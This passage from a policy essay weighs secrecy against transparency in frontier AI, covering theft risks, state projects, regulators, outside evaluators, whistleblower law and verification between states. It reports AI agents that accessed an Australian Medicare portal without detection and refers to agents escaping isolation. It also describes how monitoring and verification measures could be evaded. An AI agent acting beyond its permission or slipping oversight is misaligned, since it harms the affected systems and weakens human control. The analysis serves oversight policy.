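The second case took longer to surface. It involved access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and reported it to Australia in September. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have shortened the wait between discovery and report, but not the two months before discovery. To detect the access sooner, the company needed better logs of what its agents did on the internet and someone assigned to read them.

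Both incidents support the concern about internal use more than the case for compute disclosure. Outsiders did not know what a familiar company was doing with its existing models. The agents did not need a secret cluster or a model above some new threshold.

### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but its weights, the numbers learned in training, fit on a few portable drives. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. A thief could then run the model indefinitely without the developer's safeguards. Disclosing the amount of compute used in training would not help with any of these attacks, but a foreign intelligence service could use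 the dates of the training run and the names of people with access to the weights to decide when to act and whom to approach.

Research methods are also worth stealing. Denain and Wu observe that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. By their figures, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went on something other than final training runs. A detailed technical report could give away much of what a developer has learned about what works. Sastry and colleagues raise the same worry about reports to governments, from which a rival might learn how to reach a capability sooner than it could have alone.

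A rival state can learn more from a series of disclosed figures than from a single one. If it knew when each American training run began, it could estimate when the next jump in capability would come and plan its chip purchases or military exercises around it. It could not get those start dates from satellite images of the clusters.

Sites are also potential targets. In a war, an enemy that knew which data center served military commanders could use its missiles or saboteurs much more effectively.

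Intelligence agencies also have reason to keep their computing secret because disclosure could help their targets avoid surveillance. If the NSA disclosed how many chips it uses to process intercepted messages, foreign governments could estimate how much of their traffic it can read. If it named the AI model it uses, they could buy the commercial version and practice writing messages that the model misreads. Even learning that an agency has started to use AI for a certain kind of signal might lead a target to stop sending it.

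Some information needs to stay secret longer than other information. A training run's location and schedule are most sensitive while the run is in progress. A rival can learn very little of use from the total compute of a model that has been on sale for a year. The number of chips an intelligence agency uses to process intercepted messages may stay sensitive for as long as the agency collects such messages. Requiring developers to publish compute totals after a delay would therefore meet most of the security objections to publishing them, but it would not help with oversight of a model while it is new.

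### Whether a secret state project would calm a race

Some writers would take secrecy much further and have a government build the most advanced AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories can't keep their secrets from China and that the United States will end up with a state project. In his view, a well-guarded lead would make the world safer, because a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can slow down to work on safety.

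Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a rival would see an American bid for a decisive advantage as a threat to its survival, and would respond by starting its own project or trying to sabotage the American one.

The disagreement depends partly on what the rival can see. A project that stayed completely hidden might provoke no response. But the rival's intelligence agency would probably detect a cluster large enough to lead the field without learning what it was for. The rival's military planners would then have to guess its purpose, and their job is to prepare for the worst case.

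Sastry and colleagues offer the "missile gap" as a precedent. In the late 1950s, American estimates greatly exaggerated the Soviet missile force, which created political pressure to expand the American one. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Joe Webster's suggestion that a command center near Beijing conceals an AGI project is a small modern example of how readily people assume the worst about a closed site.

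More openness won't always help. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that information about a rival's progress sometimes makes a race worse. For instance, a country that discovers it is only slightly behind has a good reason to spend more. Aschenbrenner's point about leaks is also sound, because a lead that spies can erase in a week gives no extra time for caution.

A secret project seems more likely to speed up a race than to slow it, because its owner could hide what it was for much better than it could hide the buildings. That would change if the government closely guarded its model weights and methods but let the other side confirm a few facts, such as the size of the largest training run.

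### Reports to people who can keep a secret

The simplest compromise is a confidential report to a regulator. The EU's AI Office can already require companies to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and the US Commerce Department briefly could. The regulator can then compare companies and notice an unusual training run without revealing anything to the public or competitors.

Confidential reporting gives the regulator secrets to protect. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding every developer's figures would be "a uniquely attractive target" for spies. Employees who left to work for one of the companies would also take what they knew with them. A regulator can reduce these risks by collecting less. Total capacity in broad bands and one figure per training run would be enough to identify the leading developers, and would be much less useful to a thief than architecture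 diagrams.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would too. These evaluators could observe a new model before release and read logs of what agents did during tests. Of the measures discussed here, this one had the best chance of catching the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

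The value of inviting outside evaluators depends on terms that a company can write to suit itself. The evaluators would need access to internal models as well as those about to go on sale, and the freedom to tell a government or the public if managers ignored a warning. A chief executive's promise gives them no legal right to either. They would also need security clearances to see classified work, and the Pentagon does not have to admit people invited by a supplier.

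On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Illinois will require an audit by law starting in 2028.

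An audit of internal controls is also narrow, because an auditor can rate a company well for careful procedures even if the project itself is unwise. The accord could still be useful if auditors could examine how companies isolate their agents and how quickly they notice when one escapes.

### Protected whistleblowing

All these arrangements depend on what the company or agency chooses to show, but employees may know what it leaves out. California's SB 53 protects staff at AI developers who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

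The protection covers a fairly small group. An engineer who runs the cluster may know that the company has trained an undeclared model, but may not count as someone who works on the risk of incidents. A person with a clearance who reports classified details to a state official could still go to prison.

A 1998 law gives intelligence staff and contractors their own channel for reporting an "urgent concern". They take it to their agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and it can then go to the congressional intelligence committees. The public learns of it only if the committees choose to disclose it. But this channel can reveal facts that chip counts and satellite images can't, such as an agency's use of a model for something its own rules forbid. It also depends on an inspector general whom the president can remove, as Trump showed in 2025.

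### Verification between states

If two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal how its own models work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors first check whether large clusters are being used as their owners declare, then look for undeclared uses, whether on idle chips in a known data center or in a hidden one. The paper recommends six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a government that evades one still has to evade the others.

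| Layer | What it shows | Readiness | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A log of what each chip has done | Some features are common, but none yet withstands a determined state | Potentially high, because a flaw could expose models and data |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware | High unless both sides trust the device that reads the traffic |
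| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and separate, trusted clusters | Low for the sensors, higher for rerunning samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Potentially any violation | Could start soon | Moderate, since a source may reveal more than the violation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Could start soon | Moderate, and each side can limit the questions |
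| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | The watched state has no say, and the watcher may be unable to share its proof |

The technical layers could provide the most precise evidence, and logs from the chips themselves would leave the least room for error. But these layers are also the furthest from being ready to use, and according to the paper, determined states will probably be able to get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. The human layers need no new technology, but they work badly if only a few loyal people know about the violation.

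The power sensors rely on compute accounting. Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP and a data center has 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips can perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The owner declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun a random sample of them on a cluster that both sides trust. If the inspectors conclude that the declared jobs account for 80 percent of the total, the remaining 20 percent is about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a banned run.

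Two such data centers would together have 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of unexplained computing, enough for a banned run if the owner could link them. Inspectors therefore have to total the unexplained computing across a whole country, because small gaps at many sites could together be enough for a banned run. They also need to know the highest efficiency the owner could have achieved, because a cheating owner who reached 70 percent of the chips' peak during the unexplained hours would have enough computing for a banned run at a single site.

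Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could avoid much of this accounting by grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, since text takes little bandwidth, but the sets couldn't exchange the much larger updates that a big training run needs. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but it would also stop the owner from using those chips for large training runs that the treaty allowed.

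A simpler option is for inspectors to visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments agreed, whereas most of the technical methods they examine need years of research. The obstacle is political, since inspectors would have to enter some of the country's most valuable buildings.

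States may also want to test each other's models without handing them over. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The tester supplies the questions, the owner supplies the model weights, and the environment releases only the agreed result. This could also ease the American dispute over classified benchmarks, because a company could get a trustworthy result without learning the questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. The tester would also have to confirm that the tested weights are the ones the owner actually uses.

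All six verification layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Venado, with 2,560 chips, is near the bottom of that range, and a service for 100,000 officials that needs about 120 chips is far below it. Two governments could build all six layers and satisfy each other that neither was training a forbidden model, while their own legislators still had no information about how their agencies use the models they already have.
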